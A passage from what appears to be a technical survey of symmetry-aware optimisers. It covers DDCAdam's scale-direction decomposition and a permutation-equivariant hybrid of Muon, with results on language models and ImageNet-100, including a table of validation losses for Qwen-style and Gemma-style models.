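Shirodkar builds the symmetry into the optimiser, DDCAdam, instead of correcting the scale from time to time. DDCAdam writes each of two consecutive ReLU weight matrices as a length times a direction. Rescaling the pair by c adds log c to the logarithm of one length and subtracts log c from the logarithm of the other. The directions and the sum of the two logarithms don't change, so the optimiser can update them in the same way for every rescaled version. The difference between the logarithms, which doesn't affect the function, gets a separate update or, in a "frozen" version, none. A similar construction handles SwiGLU.

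Shirodkar measured how far this difference drifted over 4,000 steps on a small ReLU MLP. With AdamW, the drift averaged −0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.050 across three seeds. With the frozen version, it averaged 0.024, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The frozen version made the drift much more consistent across seeds but not much smaller on average, and the final losses were similar.

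The larger tests compared DDCAdam with AdamW at the same weight decay:

- **Language model.** A 12-layer SwiGLU model trained for many passes over 10 million tokens, long enough to memorise them. The gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 with DDCAdam and 5.88 with AdamW.
- **Image classifier.** A vision transformer trained on ImageNet-100 reached a validation loss of 1.71, against 2.12 with AdamW. Accuracy was the same.

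These gains can't be credited to MLP rescaling alone, because the language model's optimiser also handled symmetries of attention, normalisation and the output layer. Weight decay may also have contributed, since the same nominal setting can act more strongly in a symmetry-aware optimiser. Shirodkar found this in a related method based on Muon. On a small arithmetic task, that method generalised after 4,160 steps and plain Muon after 5,080. Plain Muon needed only 4,120 steps once its weight decay matched that method's effective strength.

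How weight decay acts on the new coordinates also matters. In a network that needed its hidden layer to solve the task, applying decay to the logarithm of the layer's scale drove the scale to zero and reduced accuracy to chance, while applying it to the scale itself preserved full accuracy.

### Optimisers built around permutations

*Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* starts from SwiGLU's permutation symmetry instead. Muon is equivariant under any rotation of the hidden dimension, which is more than the layer requires. Requiring equivariance only under permutations allows other updates, including ones that treat each hidden unit separately. The paper's hybrid method first normalises the update of each hidden unit, using the rows of the gate and value matrices and the columns of the down matrix, and then applies a Muon-like step.

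The paper compares the hybrid with Muon on the MLP matrices of two kinds of language model trained on 10 billion tokens. It repeats the comparison with three optimisers for the embedding and output matrices. The table gives the final validation loss.

| model | embedding and output optimiser | Muon on MLPs | hybrid on MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B style | row normalisation | 2.7943 | 2.7927 |
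| Qwen3-0.6B style | hybrid | 2.7774 | 2.7710 |
| Qwen3-0.6B style | AdamW | 2.7996 | 2.8009 |
| Gemma 3 1B style | row normalisation | 2.7434 | 2.7251 |
| Gemma 3 1B style | hybrid | 2.7492 | 2.7160 |
| Gemma 3 1B style | AdamW | 2.7761 | 2.7562 |

The hybrid lowered the loss in five of the six comparisons. The reductions were 0.018 to 0.033 for the Gemma-style model but at most 0.006 for the Qwen-style model, whose loss rose slightly in the remaining comparison. According to the paper, the difference may come from the shape of the matrices. The Gemma-style model has six hidden units per input dimension and the Qwen-style model has three, so uneven gradients across units may matter more in the Gemma-style model.

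Muon already respects permutations, so these gains don't come from restoring that symmetry. Normalising each unit first does change how the optimiser responds to rescaling. If we multiply one unit's value vector by κ, its gradient becomes κ times smaller, and normalisation removes that factor before the Muon-like step can spread it to other units. The hybrid still isn't equivariant under rescaling, because the unit receives the same update as before instead of one κ times as large.
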